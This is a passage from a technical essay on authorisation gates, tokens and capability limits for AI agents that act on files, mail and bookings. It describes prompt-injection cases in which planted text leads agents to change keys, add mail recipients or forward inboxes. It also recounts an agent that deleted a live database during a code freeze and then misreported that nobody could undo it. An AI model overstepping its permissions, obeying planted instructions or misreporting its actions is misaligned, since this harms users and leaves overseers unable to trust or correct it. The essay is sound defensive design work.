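A rule about /records/2025 and the agent's call both identify the resource by name, but the operating system acts on an object. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many known exploits of coding agents to this mismatch, in which a check approves a name and a later step maps that name to a different object.

Suppose an employee has created /shared/last-year as a symbolic link, a file system entry that points to another location, and it points to the protected folder /records/2025. The agent calls `write_file` on /shared/last-year/summary.txt. A gate that compares this text with "/records/2025" finds no match and allows the write, which changes the protected folder. This can happen without anyone planning it. The gate has to follow links as the operating system would, to /records/2025/summary.txt, before it checks whether the resource is protected.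 On a file system that ignores capital letters, it also has to treat /Records/2025 as the same folder. Teaching slides from UT Austin show the same mistake with a list of allowed folders, where the requested name is inside an allowed folder but the object it refers to is outside.

Resolving the name once may not be enough, since another process could change the link after the check but before the write. Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, therefore records the identifier that the file system gives the object. When it opens a file to read, it compares the file's identifier with the approved one, and the read fails if they differ. Some files have several equally valid names, and the system can't determine whether one of the others is protected, so it requires approval before reading such a file. These details are easy to get wrong, and Commey found eight flaws while building and reviewing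 the system, seven of them mismatches between names and the objects they refer to.

Folders cause a different problem. If the agent calls `delete_directory` on /records, the name is already fully resolved, and /records may have no protection of its own. But deleting it also deletes /records/2025, which is protected. The gate therefore has to check everything inside the folder that the operation would remove. This case is common, since the agents in Leong's experiment mostly chose the parent folder.

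The gate also has to check the folders above a resource. A file such as /records/2025/march.xlsx probably has no label of its own and inherits its status from its folder. Checks on parent folders and checks on a folder's contents apply to different calls. If /records/2025 is protected, the gate should still allow a new file to be written to /records/2026, because this changes nothing in /records/2025, even though both folders have the same parent. The gate should refuse calls to delete, move or rename /records, because they would affect both folders.

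If one resource in a group has a Delete lock, Azure refuses to delete the parent group and leaves the unlocked resources in place too. This seems the better design for an agent, because a partial deletion would leave it with a state that neither it nor the user expected.

Many targets aren't files. A call to a calendar or a travel site contains arguments that only the application can interpret. Zhou and Zhang point out that AC4A therefore relies on the application to supply functions that translate each call into the permissions it needs. If such a function is wrong, the gate will apply its rules to the wrong resource. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), a study of systems of cooperating agents, has its resolver return an explicit symbol, ⊥, when it can't identify the object. The first refusal in the pseudocode serves the same purpose, because a gate that had to guess the target would sometimes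 guess an unprotected one.

Protected resources are hardest for a gate to recognise when commands are written as free text. Anthropic warns that a rule matching command text covers the form the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

### Sending

Mailing the accounts to a stranger changes no file in /records/2025. A gate that looks only for changes to protected files will allow it, yet the company can't undo it, because revoking access does not recall information that someone has already received. A check for destructive tools may not catch it either. MCP's annotations distinguish destructive changes from additive ones, and a sent message only adds something, so a server could honestly label its mail tool as non-destructive. (A separate annotation marks tools that interact with the outside world.)

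Whether a send is acceptable depends on both its content and its recipient. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send an approved summary to Alice, the contact at a partner company. The agent may take her address from a trusted directory, because this fills in a detail of something the user has already permitted. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well, following it would add a new recipient, which the document has no authority to do. But if the system has reduced the user's decision to a general permission to send mail, the mail service can verify that permission correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

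Zhou and Zhang write the missing requirement as

α(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

where *P* is the policy the user approved, *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it, and ℰ gives the effects those controls allow. The function α translates these effects into the terms of the policy, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. Delivery to Bob belongs to the set on the left but not to the set on the right, so the condition fails.

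Suppose the office agent's company allows only one outsider, its external accountant, to receive the 2025 accounts. Before `send_email` runs, the gate would resolve every address, including copied recipients and the members of mailing lists. It would then identify the attachments and check whether each recipient may receive each one. If any recipient may not receive one of the attachments, the gate would refuse the whole message.

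A gate can use an attachment's path to look up whether it is protected. The body of the message is harder to check, because the agent may have read the accounts and typed out the totals. Commey's system scans outgoing web requests for patterns such as private keys and access credentials, and refuses any request that contains them. This works for secrets with a recognisable format, but not for a figure such as last year's turnover. A cruder approach is to block every tool that reaches the outside world for the rest of the session once the agent has read private data. The MCP post suggests that a policy engine could enforce this rule. It would stop the agent from sending the totals, but also from confirming a lunch appointment after it had opened the accounts.

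Checking the parts of a message separately can also miss protected information that appears only when the parts are combined. *Deny Without Disabling* describes two agents that contribute 12 and 34, which a third agent joins into the access code 1234. A check that looks for the complete code in each contribution finds nothing, so the gate has to examine the combined message before it is sent.

### Status that depends on the state

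A booking that the customer may cancel only before departure can't have a permanent label, because its status changes at departure. The gate has to compute the status from the record each time, for example by treating the booking as protected once the departure time has passed. The cancellation gate in the airline study checks the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown any part of the journey.

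The gate reads these facts from the database, so claims by the user or the agent don't affect its decision. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the user gives a false time to obtain a cancellation, and the gate blocks the cancellation. Commey treats the agent's explanations the same way. Each request includes a statement of intent, which the system records and shows to human reviewers but never uses to authorise anything.

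Whether a resource is protected can depend on what the agent has already done. One of the airline gates refuses changes to any record the agent hasn't read during the session. In Commey's system, an agent may read back a file it wrote without the approval a rule would otherwise require, as long as the content hasn't changed since.

This only works for rules that code can decide from the current state and the arguments, such as "no cancellations after departure". Code can't decide whether a cancellation is justified on compassionate grounds, and Reddy and colleagues exclude policies that need legal interpretation or human judgement.

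The state may also change after the check. If the gate approves a cancellation a minute before departure but the database records it a minute after departure, the approval was correct when given but is out of date when recorded. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) calls the facts an authorisation depends on its "premises" and requires them to hold when the effect becomes durable. For a booking, the database could check the departure time and record the cancellation in one indivisible step.

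### Resources without a label

Google Cloud's *Deny policies* contains two rules against deleting projects that look almost interchangeable. One denies deletion if the project has the tag `prod`, and the other denies it unless the project has the tag `test`. For a user who isn't exempt and otherwise has permission to delete projects, they work out as follows:

| Project's tag | Deny if tagged `prod` | Deny unless tagged `test` |
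|---|---|---|
| `prod` | Refused | Refused |
| `dev` | Allowed | Refused |
| `test` | Allowed | Allowed |
| None | Allowed | Refused |

The last row matters most. If someone forgets to tag a production project, the first rule leaves it open to deletion but the second does not. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours the second rule. Google Cloud also fails closed when it can't evaluate a condition, so the denial applies.

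Not every unlabelled resource needs protection. Commey's system allows actions inside the agent's working folder by default, with 26 rules for exceptions such as likely credentials and files that other programs will later run. This default is defensible because the system keeps the agent out of everything outside that folder, and a coding agent that needed authorisation for every ordinary source file would be of little use.

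Inheritance can reduce labelling. If the office company protects /records instead of /records/2025, next year's folder will be protected as soon as it is created. Azure's locks also cover resources added later. The company would then need a status that permits adding files but not changing or deleting old ones, or the agent could no longer file this year's invoices.

### Who can change the status

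Anderson's requirement that a check be tamperproof also covers the data the check reads, such as the office agent's list of protected folders. Ordinary administrator roles often include permission to change such data. In Azure, a lock can prevent a resource from being deleted, but anyone with the Owner role can delete the lock. An agent with an Owner's credential can therefore delete the lock and then the resource. To prevent this, the agent needs its own credential without permission to delete locks.

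Configuration files need protection too. Claude Code saves some of its permission rules in a folder named .claude inside the repository where the agent is working. It treats that folder as a protected path and asks before writing there, unless it is running in a mode that skips such prompts. Anthropic recommends that mode only for isolated environments. An organisation can also put certain restrictions in centrally managed settings that individual users can't override.

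When a resource's status is computed from a record, it is easy to overlook that an agent can change the status by editing the record. A booking agent that is allowed to change departure dates can turn a booking that nobody may cancel into one that anybody may cancel, without touching the gate or any label. Inherited status has a similar weakness, because a file moved out of /records/2025 takes on the status of its new folder. The gate should therefore decide whether to allow a move based on the file's status before the move. For a date change, it should decide based on what the new date would permit.

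## How does an authorisation token open the gate?

Some changes to protected resources are legitimate, so a gate needs a way to let them through. An authorisation token is a hard-to-forge record that permits a specified action on a specified resource for a limited time. The gate can check the token without judging whether the action is wise, because someone with authority has already made that judgement.

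### From refusal to deletion

Suppose the office agent calls `delete_directory` on /records/2025/drafts, a folder of superseded drafts. The folder inherits its protection from the accounts folder, and no token covers the call, so the gate blocks it. The harness then shows the request to the finance manager, who is responsible for the accounts.

The manager needs to see the full effect of the action, not just the agent's goal. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on approvals for agents, recommends preparing an "intent", a complete description of that effect. The intent lists the targets, the values, the timing and any conditions that must still hold when the action runs. If the manager approved only "free some disk space", the agent would choose the folders afterwards, and she would have approved deletions she had never seen.

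If she agrees to the exact request, a trusted service issues a valid token. The agent repeats the call, the gate verifies the token and marks it as spent, and the harness deletes the drafts. The lecture adds a receipt, which records who approved the action and what changed. The agent's own report is a poor substitute because it may be wrong. In a July 2025 accident described in the lecture, an agent wiped a live database during a code freeze and then wrongly claimed that nobody could undo it.

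A policy can take the manager's place, for instance by approving the deletion of any draft more than two years old. If no policy applies and the manager is on holiday, the drafts are not deleted because, according to the lecture, an operator's absence must never count as permission.

Minting needs the closest guarding, because anyone who can obtain tokens at will can open the gate. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) describes a prototype for Claude Code that can mint tokens in two ways. One starts from permission rules the user has already set. The other is meant to mint a token when the user approves a single request, but it mints one for any request it receives, without checking that the user said yes. Wang discloses this flaw, and the experiments don't rely on that part of the prototype.

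The approval also has to arrive through a channel that the agent can't write to. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, every user message carries a cryptographic signature made with that user's secret key, and a tool call succeeds only within a limited time after a verified message. A document claiming that the finance manager has approved the deletion may lead the model to make the call, but it doesn't authorise the call.

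### What each field prevents

Designs differ in the fields they include. These seven cover the most obvious misuses:

| Field | Value for the drafts | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The office agent | Another agent uses the token |
| Action | `delete_directory` | Permission to add a file serves to delete one |
| Resource | /records/2025/drafts | The agent deletes a different folder |
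| Digest of the exact request | A fingerprint of the call and all its arguments | An argument changes after the approval |
| Approver | The finance manager | Someone with no authority over the accounts approves the request |
| Expiry | 14:15 today | The agent uses a forgotten token next week |
| Single-use number | A random number | The agent deletes the folder again after someone has restored it |

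A digest is a short value computed from data so that any change to the data gives a different value. The digest covers the whole request, but the action and resource also have their own fields so that a person can read them and a policy can refer to them. The digest protects everything else, such as the body of an email, which would be too long to copy into the token.

Wang's token also includes the session, so a permission from Monday's conversation doesn't carry over to Tuesday's. *AgentCap* (2026), a similar design, adds a limit on the number of calls, so one approval can cover several. Its gate also checks whether anyone has revoked the token, since the manager may change her mind before it expires.

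A token created from a standing rule can't contain the digest of an exact request, because nobody has made the request yet. Wang's prototype puts a digest of the rule's text in that field instead. The token still specifies the agent, session and expiry, but it permits every request that matches the rule.

### How the gate detects a forgery

The office agent has `write_file`, so it could write a file that looks like a token. The gate tells real tokens from imitations using a message authentication code, a short value computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone who has the key can check the value by recomputing it, but producing the right value for a new or altered message isn't feasible without the key.

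Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, specified a widely used way of computing such codes. For a token, it gives

tag = HMAC(key, fields)

and the full definition, for a key *K* and a message *m*, is

HMAC(*K*, *m*) = H((*K* ⊕ opad) ‖ H((*K* ⊕ ipad) ‖ *m*))

H is a cryptographic hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ combines them bit by bit using exclusive-or (XOR). The strings ipad and opad are fixed and public. The computation pads the key with zeros to their length, then XORs it with each string to make two variants of the key. It hashes the message together with the ipad variant, then hashes the resulting digest together with the opad variant.

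The minting service computes the tag and attaches it to the fields. The gate computes the tag again from the fields it receives, and refuses the token if the two tags differ. Anyone holding the token can read the fields, because the tag doesn't hide them.

The minting service and the gate have to compute the tag from identical bytes. If one lists the agent first and the other lists the action first, the gate will reject a genuine token. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by sorting the fields and removing spaces before computing the tag.

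HMAC uses the same key to make and check tokens, so a gate that can verify a token could also mint one. *AgentCap* uses a public-key signature instead. The minting service signs with a private key, and the gate verifies with a public key that can't produce signatures. This is better for a company with many gates, because someone who breaks into one gate can't use its key to mint tokens.

### One token and five calls

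The finance manager approves the deletion at 14:00, and the service mints a token with a 15-minute expiry, the same period as in the UT Austin example:

```
fields = {
    agent:     "office-agent"
    action:    "delete_directory"
    resource:  "/records/2025/drafts"
    request:   "5d0b..."    # digest of the complete call
    approver:  "finance-manager"
    expires:   14:15
    number:    "c41e..."    # random, valid once
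}
tag = HMAC(key, fields)
```

When a call arrives, the gate resolves the path as before and then runs these checks:

```
check(call, caller, fields, tag, now):

    if HMAC(key, fields) != tag:
        return REFUSE, "Token altered or forged."
    if caller != fields.agent:
        return REFUSE, "Token issued to another agent."
    if digest(call) != fields.request:
        return REFUSE, "Not the request that was approved."
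    if now >= fields.expires:
        return REFUSE, "Token expired."
    if not spend_once(fields.number):
        return REFUSE, "Token already used."
    return ALLOW
```

The harness sets `caller`, because a model could write any name into its call. Each row of the table is a separate case, except the last, which happens after the first.

| Time | Call | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | Delete /records/2025/drafts | Allowed |
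| 14:05 | Delete /records/2025 | Refused, not the approved request |
| 14:05 | Delete /records/2025, with the token edited to match | Refused, token altered |
| 14:20 | Delete /records/2025/drafts for the first time | Refused, token expired |
| 14:06 | Delete /records/2025/drafts again | Refused, token already used |

If someone changes the path in the call, the tag stays valid but the digest no longer matches. They could edit the token to fit the new path, but then the tag would be wrong, and only someone with the key can correct it. The gate marks the number as used only after all the other checks pass, so a call that fails an earlier check doesn't use up the manager's approval.

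All five verdicts are correct, but the checks don't detect changes to the folder's contents. If a colleague saves the signed accounts in the drafts folder at 14:03, the call at 14:05 still matches the token, and the harness deletes the accounts. The UT Austin lecture proposes putting conditions, such as the contents being unchanged, into the intent and checking them again just before the action runs. For the drafts, the intent could include a digest of the folder's contents. If the contents have changed, the gate should refuse the call and the manager should see a new request.

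### Approved once, carried out twice

Two copies of an agent might present the same token at the same moment. If the gate first looked up the number and then marked it as used, both copies could pass the lookup before the gate marked it. The gate therefore has to do both in one indivisible step, which `spend_once` represents. *aiAuthZ* does this for its signed messages in a store that all parts of the system share. The store can discard a number once the message is too old to be valid, by default after 300 seconds.

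Single-use tokens can still let an action happen twice if the service issues two tokens from one confirmation. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user has confirmed one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent concludes that the transfer failed and asks again, and the service issues a second token from the same confirmation. The second token allows another transfer, so the user pays $1,000 in total.

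Agents often make such repeat requests, even without an attacker. Xu and colleagues ran three families of models on 282 high-risk actions and left the outcome uncertain in four ways. In 39.8 percent of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent call again. The rate was 58 percent after a lost reply, 46 percent after a timeout, 31 percent after an ambiguous result and 24 percent after a restart or a handover to another agent. Every run had an uncertain outcome by design, so these rates don't describe ordinary work.

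The remedy is to count uses of the approval as well as the token. In Xu and colleagues' system, the service keeps one lasting record for each pair of an action and a confirmation. If it receives a second request for the same pair, it returns the existing record and grants no new permission. The record's status changes from "issued" to "prepared" before the harness makes the call, and to "committed" once the tool confirms the result. If the reply gets lost, the harness retries with the same identifying key, and a bank that recognises the key returns the earlier result without paying again.

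For an approval that permits *b* uses, this gives

*N*(effects) ≤ *N*(admitted calls) ≤ *N*(issued permissions) ≤ *b*

The first inequality holds only if the receiving service recognises repeated keys. Otherwise, a retry can repeat the effect. *PACE* (2026), another token system, has the same limit. It records each call before sending it, and after a crash it retries only if it can prove that the call was never sent.

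Xu and colleagues also built a version in which a server keeps the whole record and the calling program holds only a reference to it. This version prevented repeats just as well. A signature matters when a token passes through places the gate doesn't control. If approvals never leave a store that only trusted code can write to, an ordinary database entry can serve the same purpose.

### Why the model shouldn't hold the key or the token

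A system can put a token in the prompt and tell the model that it may delete files only if it has one. Leong built this and calls the result advisory, because the model may ignore it. Signing the token doesn't change this, since the model reads it as text like any other written rule. In Leong's design, only the harness enforces the limit, by separately verifying a token before it runs any high-risk call. When Leong planted a forged note in the experiment described earlier, three of the four models tested attempted the forbidden call in at least 99 percent of trials, and the harness refused every attempt that lacked a token.

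The model must not have access to the key, because an agent with the key can create its own tokens or pass the key to someone else who will. Keeping the key out of the prompt isn't enough if the agent can read it from a file. Wang's prototype never sends the key to the model, but it stores the key on disk under the same user account that runs the agent. Wang acknowledges that the prototype doesn't reliably prevent an agent from reading it there, and says a production system would need a real barrier, such as a separate account or dedicated hardware. Krawczyk and colleagues recommend replacing keys periodically, which limits the damage if one leaks.

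The case for hiding the token from the model is weaker but still good. A token in the model's context can end up in a log, an email or the instructions to another agent. The agent field and the single-use number limit what a thief could do with it, but the model doesn't need to see it. In Leong's sandbox tests, the harness issues the token before it calls the model, keeps it, and compares it with the path in whatever call the model makes. The office agent would repeat its call after the manager's approval, and the gate would find the matching token itself.

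### Capabilities and sessions

Computer scientists call an unforgeable permission of this kind a capability. The idea goes back to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn on computers that run several programs at once. In their approach, a program refers to a resource through a capability, which both identifies the resource and grants the right to use it.

Most agents work differently. According to *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026), a coding agent's tools often have "ambient authority", which means that naming a file is enough to act on it. The harness runs with all the user's privileges, and the model picks which files to name. This makes the harness a confused deputy, a program that someone without its authority can trick into misusing that authority. If an attacker plants a line of text that gets the model to name the wrong folder, the harness can delete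 that folder using the user's privileges.

Capabilities also need to be easy to narrow. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, found a neat way to do this with HMAC. A service creates a credential, called a macaroon, with the tag *t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*), where *K* is the service's secret key and *id* is a public identifier. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a restriction *c*₁, such as "read only", by using the old tag as the key for a new one:

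*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, *c*₁)

The holder passes on the identifier, the restriction and *t*₁, but not *t*₀. The recipient can add another restriction in the same way, with *t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, *c*₂). Removing "read only" would require *t*₀, which the recipient doesn't have and can't work out from *t*₁. The service starts from *K*, recomputes the whole chain, and checks that the request meets every restriction. Nobody has to ask the service for a new credential to add a restriction.

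A drawback of the HMAC version of macaroons is that only the target service can verify them. Birgisson and colleagues also concede that macaroons' only real advantages over earlier systems based on public-key certificates are efficiency and ease of adoption. Those advantages are substantial, though, since cloud services had hardly adopted the earlier systems.

The services had adopted bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. Birgisson and colleagues include OAuth tokens in this category. OAuth is the usual standard by which a user lets an application act on an account. An OAuth token normally has a scope and an expiry, but the scope tends to be broad, such as permission to send mail from the account. An agent with that permission can send any message to anyone for the whole session, whereas a per-action token would cover one message to one list of recipients.

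The credential in the PocketOS accident was also a broad bearer token, so the agent only had to find it to use it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that systems should decide whether to allow each tool call as it is made, instead of trusting a broad credential from the start. They point out that holding a credential doesn't establish whose authority the agent is using or for what task.

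A company can use per-action authorisation tokens without replacing OAuth. The harness can keep the OAuth credential away from the model and use it only for calls the gate allows. Asking a person to approve every call would soon exhaust their attention, so per-action tokens make most sense for protected resources, with standing rules for the rest.

### Passing narrower authority to a sub-agent

A main agent often splits a task among sub-agents, each with its own context. If they all share one set of permissions, that set has to include everything any of them needs. Bouras and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks an agent to fix failing tests. A runner sub-agent runs the tests and a patcher sub-agent edits the source code. An attacker has planted an instruction in the test output to change a security key in the source code. When the runner reads the instruction, it can make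 the change, because the shared permissions include the source code access that the patcher needs.

CapScope gives each sub-agent its own permissions. Before the agent reads any file contents, a separate model call uses only the user's request and the project's file names to predict which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code validates the prediction and fixes it as the limit for the whole task. When the main agent delegates, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent, and the harness drops any that fall outside the limit. CapScope checks every later call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

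Each permission *c* consists of a type of effect (read, write or execute) and a test φ that accepts or rejects the arguments of a call. A permission *c′* is no broader than *c* if both have the same type and

for all arguments *a*, φ′(*a*) implies φ(*a*)

Permission to write anywhere under src/ can therefore be narrowed to permission to write src/parser.py, but not the other way round. In the example, the runner can read and run the tests but cannot write anything. The main agent may also have no write permission of its own, yet still be able to grant the patcher one within the ceiling. This is sensible for an agent that reads a lot of untrusted text.

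Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs. They planted an instruction in one of five places, such as a source comment or the test output, and repeated each combination three times under four sets of permissions.

| Permissions | Planted action took effect | Repair succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 |
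| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 |
| CapScope, separate permissions per agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison because both policies were fitted to the task before the agent read anything harmful. Separate permissions cut successful attacks from 33 to 3 without reducing the number of repairs. The model could still be persuaded under CapScope, where it proposed the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness blocked the action in nearly all of them.

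The three remaining successes all came through an instruction file that the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues trace such cases to permissions that were wider than the subtask needed, or to planted text that influenced how the main agent described the subtask. CapScope can't correct a permission it has deliberately granted. Permissions were too narrow in two of the seven failed repairs, where the initial prediction had left out the write permission that the patcher needed. On average, runs took more than twice as long as they did without restrictions, partly because the model kept retrying blocked calls.

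The experiment used a single model, qwen3.5-flash, and the planted actions were plausible ones that no simple list would forbid. The size of the effect may differ a lot for other models and larger projects, but the reason for it should still apply, because no prompt can make a runner write if it has no means of writing.

CapScope keeps its permissions inside the harness, so it doesn't sign them. If a sub-agent runs on another machine, its authority has to be sent as a token. *AgentCap* requires a delegated token to have the same action and resource as its parent, no larger a budget and no later an expiry. A limit on further delegation must fall by at least one at each step, so no chain of sub-agents can go on forever. Because these rules compare each token only with its parent, they would by themselves let an agent with permission for one deletion give two sub-agents permission for one deletion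 each. Xu and colleagues prevent this by deducting the sub-agent's share from the parent's budget when the delegation happens.

### What did the manager approve?

A token can pass every check and still let through something the approver never saw, because the effect of a request may depend on things outside it. Suppose the office agent asks to run a clean-up script that reads the folders to delete from a separate file, folders.txt. The manager reviews and approves the script, but before the agent runs it, a colleague adds /records/2025 to folders.txt. The token still passes because the agent, the command and the script are unchanged since the manager approved them, and the script deletes the accounts in that folder.

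Wang found that a token made of recorded fields can't detect this kind of change. In one scenario, an approved command triggered another program in the repository, and that program had an effect the approval didn't cover. This happened in 9 of 20 runs without the token and in 8 of 20 with it. The same token stopped every attempt by an agent to use another agent's permission.

Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often the other files that a run reads change while the approved file stays the same. The study covers 20 public repositories, each with a file that someone might be asked to approve, such as the instructions for deploying a program. Hossen traced which other files each run would read, then checked 5,251 commits (recorded sets of changes). Of these, 542 changed at least one file that the run reads. In 296 of the 542 (54.6 percent), the approved file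 itself stayed the same, so a check on that file alone would have passed them.

These were ordinary changes by developers, with no attacker involved. The figure isn't an average for all software, because Hossen searched for repositories in which one file leads to others. A single repository accounts for 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6 percent. Even so, such changes appeared in 15 of the 20 repositories.

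In a copy of one repository, Hossen changed one line in a settings file, which reduced the number of people who must approve a high-risk change from one to zero. The approved file, which contained the policy itself, remained byte-for-byte identical.

### Binding every file that the run reads

Hossen calls the missing property authority-set integrity. A task's authority set is all the repository files that its run is configured to read, including the file shown to the approver. An approval has authority-set integrity if it binds every file in that set, meaning that a change to any of them invalidates the approval. It is also exact if it binds no other files, so unrelated changes leave it valid.

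Hossen compares four ways of binding an approval to files:

| Binding | What the approval records | What ends the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | The digest of one file | A change to that file | Misses the other files that the run reads |
| Authority set | One digest computed over all the files in the set | A change to any of them | Fails if the set is incomplete |
| Manifest | The digest of a list that gives each file's own digest | A change to the list or to a listed file | Fails if the list is incomplete |
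| Commit | The identifier of a snapshot of the whole repository | Any later change, related or not | Can't express an approval meant to last |

For a single run, binding the approval to a commit is the simplest sound choice, and Hossen recommends it wherever possible. The finance manager would approve the script and folders.txt as they stood at 14:00, and the agent would run those versions. Binding to a commit doesn't suit a standing approval, such as a rule that lets an agent deploy a program whenever the tests pass, because the next commit would end the approval. In the 20 repositories, an approval bound to the authority set would have needed renewal on about one commit in ten. A standing rule that matches only the text of a command, as in Claude Code, would never have needed renewal, however much the files the command depends on changed.

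Someone has to list the files an approval depends on, and the agent seems a natural choice because it has already read the repository. Hossen tested this in June 2026 with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent received four tasks, several times each, and had to produce a digest covering all the files the approval depended on. In 59 of 62 valid runs, the digest covered every file that Hossen had identified by hand. In 35 of those 59 runs, it also covered extra files, which is safe but causes unnecessary renewals.

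Two of the three failures were dangerous. In both, Claude Code was preparing an approval record for a deployment that depends on 42 configuration files, and it left out all 42, although its written summaries mentioned the tool that reads them. Both records had the right format and a correct digest of the five files they did cover, so a gate would have accepted them and then failed to detect any later change to the configuration. In the third failure, the agent covered every file but computed the digest in a slightly different format, so a gate would have refused the record.

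A success rate of 59 in 62 would be good for a suggestion but is poor for a security check, especially as the failures look the same as the successes. Asking the agent whether one file is enough doesn't help much. The two agents said one file wasn't enough in 44 of 48 runs where the task depended on several files, but also in 15 of 16 runs where it depended on only one. The human auditors found the job hard too. Of 30 sets they examined, they left only 8 unchanged and had to exclude 10.

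Hossen concludes that the gate should compute the digest itself and take the list of files from a source it can verify. One such source is the plan that some deployment tools can save, which includes the configuration they have read. A project can also keep a reviewed list of the files, or the gate can bind whole folders, which requires more renewals. The folders must be chosen carefully, because in two of the three multi-file tasks, one relevant file was outside the folders that held the rest. None of these methods covers what a run fetches from outside the repository, such as a software package from a public registry, so those downloads need a separate check.

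## Where in the system should the check run?

A check can stop only the actions that pass through it, so its position determines what it covers. A check close to the model can take the user's task into account but may miss other ways of reaching a resource. Placing the check at the resource covers requests from every route, but information about the user's task is usually unavailable there. Protecting something valuable therefore tends to require more than one check.

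### A gate on one tool

Suppose the company gives the office agent a fourth tool, `run_command`, which runs any command the model writes, because staff want the agent to convert spreadsheets and compress archives. A command shell can do almost anything the user's account can do, including deleting /records/2025. The gate on `delete_directory` still works, but it doesn't check deletions made through the shell.

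A stray credential causes the same problem. If the accounts are on a file server and an administrator has left a server password in a file the agent can read, the agent may be able to log in and delete the folder. The PocketOS agent found its credential in a similar way.

Both cases are failures of complete mediation. The rule about the folder and the code that applies it are correct, but some accesses to the folder never pass through that code. Adding a pattern for each dangerous command is a poor fix, because nobody can list every command that would affect the folder.

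The company has three better remedies. It can remove the credential, although this means finding every copy. It can also make credentials expire with the task and make them work only with a key held by the harness, as Silverlock recommends in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare. An agent that found such a credential in a log couldn't use it without the key.

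The company can also replace `run_command` with two narrower tools, one that converts spreadsheets and one that compresses archives. Or it can enforce the limit at the resource, by having the file server refuse the deletion however the request arrives. An office agent can probably manage without a shell, but a coding agent usually can't, so it depends more on limits enforced at the resource or on a sandbox.

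### Five positions

| Position | Actions it covers | Information it can use | Who can change it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the tool | Calls to that tool | The exact meaning of the arguments, but little about the task | The tool's developer | Every other tool |
| In the harness, before each call | Calls that the harness runs | The user's request, the session and the arguments | Whoever configures the harness | What a program does once it has started |
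| In a gateway | Calls to tools behind the gateway | The user's identity and role, and the arguments | The platform's administrators | The harness's built-in tools and any direct connection |
| In the operating system's sandbox | File and network access by confined processes | Paths and destinations, but not the purpose | Whoever configures the sandbox | Unconfined processes, and what a permitted service does with a request |
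| In the service that holds the resource | Every request to the resource | The resource's current state and the caller's credential | The service's owner and administrators | The user's task, and where data goes after a permitted read |

In every row, the agent itself joins the people who can change the check if it can write to the check's code or settings.

### Inside the tool

A check written into `delete_directory` runs no matter which harness calls the tool, and the developer who writes it knows exactly what the arguments mean. But every tool that can change the accounts needs the same check, and the company may have written few of its tools itself. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. Their developers may not all check the same things.

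This position works best when the tool is so narrow that there is little left to check. In an example from Silverlock, a finance agent compares two ledgers every night and posts a summary to a messaging channel. Trusted code stores the result in a fixed format, with a status and some totals but no free text, and returns an identifier. The posting tool accepts only that identifier and always posts to the same channel. An instruction planted in a ledger can't make this tool send the account history to a stranger, because the tool has no argument for a recipient or a message.

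### In the harness

A check in the harness can cover many tools at once, and it can use information that exists nowhere else, such as what the user asked for and what the agent has already read. The main coding agents and agent frameworks now let developers add one. Uchibeke lists working integrations of his product with Claude Code, Cursor, OpenClaw, LangChain and CrewAI.

Claude Code's permission rules and hooks work at this position. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules. An organisation's administrators can disable the mode that skips permission prompts.

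Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes hooks as giving "deterministic control" because they run at fixed points, not when the model chooses to run them. This is true of the calls a hook applies to, but the hook's author must choose those calls. For example, a hook in Anthropic's developer documentation protects a settings file named .env. It runs only when the agent calls a tool that writes files, and it denies the call if the path leads to .env. The protection is reliable for those tools, but the harness never runs this hook for a shell command.

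Applying the hook to the shell as well would help only partly. The harness can inspect a command before running it, but can't monitor every file the program then opens. Uchibeke quotes NVIDIA security guidance that "application-level controls are insufficient" because the application can't monitor what happens once a subprocess takes over. His own product is an application-level control, and he presents sandboxes as a complement to it.

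### Progent and policies written for each task

A fixed set of rules has to suit every task the agent might receive, so it will permit much that any one task doesn't need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a separate policy for each task and narrows or widens it as the work proceeds.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule matches.

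In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. A language model reads the request and writes the first policy, which permits only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. The model therefore proposes a wider policy that also allows reading emails and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the account name, the model proposes a narrower policy that allows posts only to that account.

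The risk is that one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and that the model writing the policy obeys it. Shi and colleagues therefore have ordinary code compare each proposed policy with the current one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* is a narrowing if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

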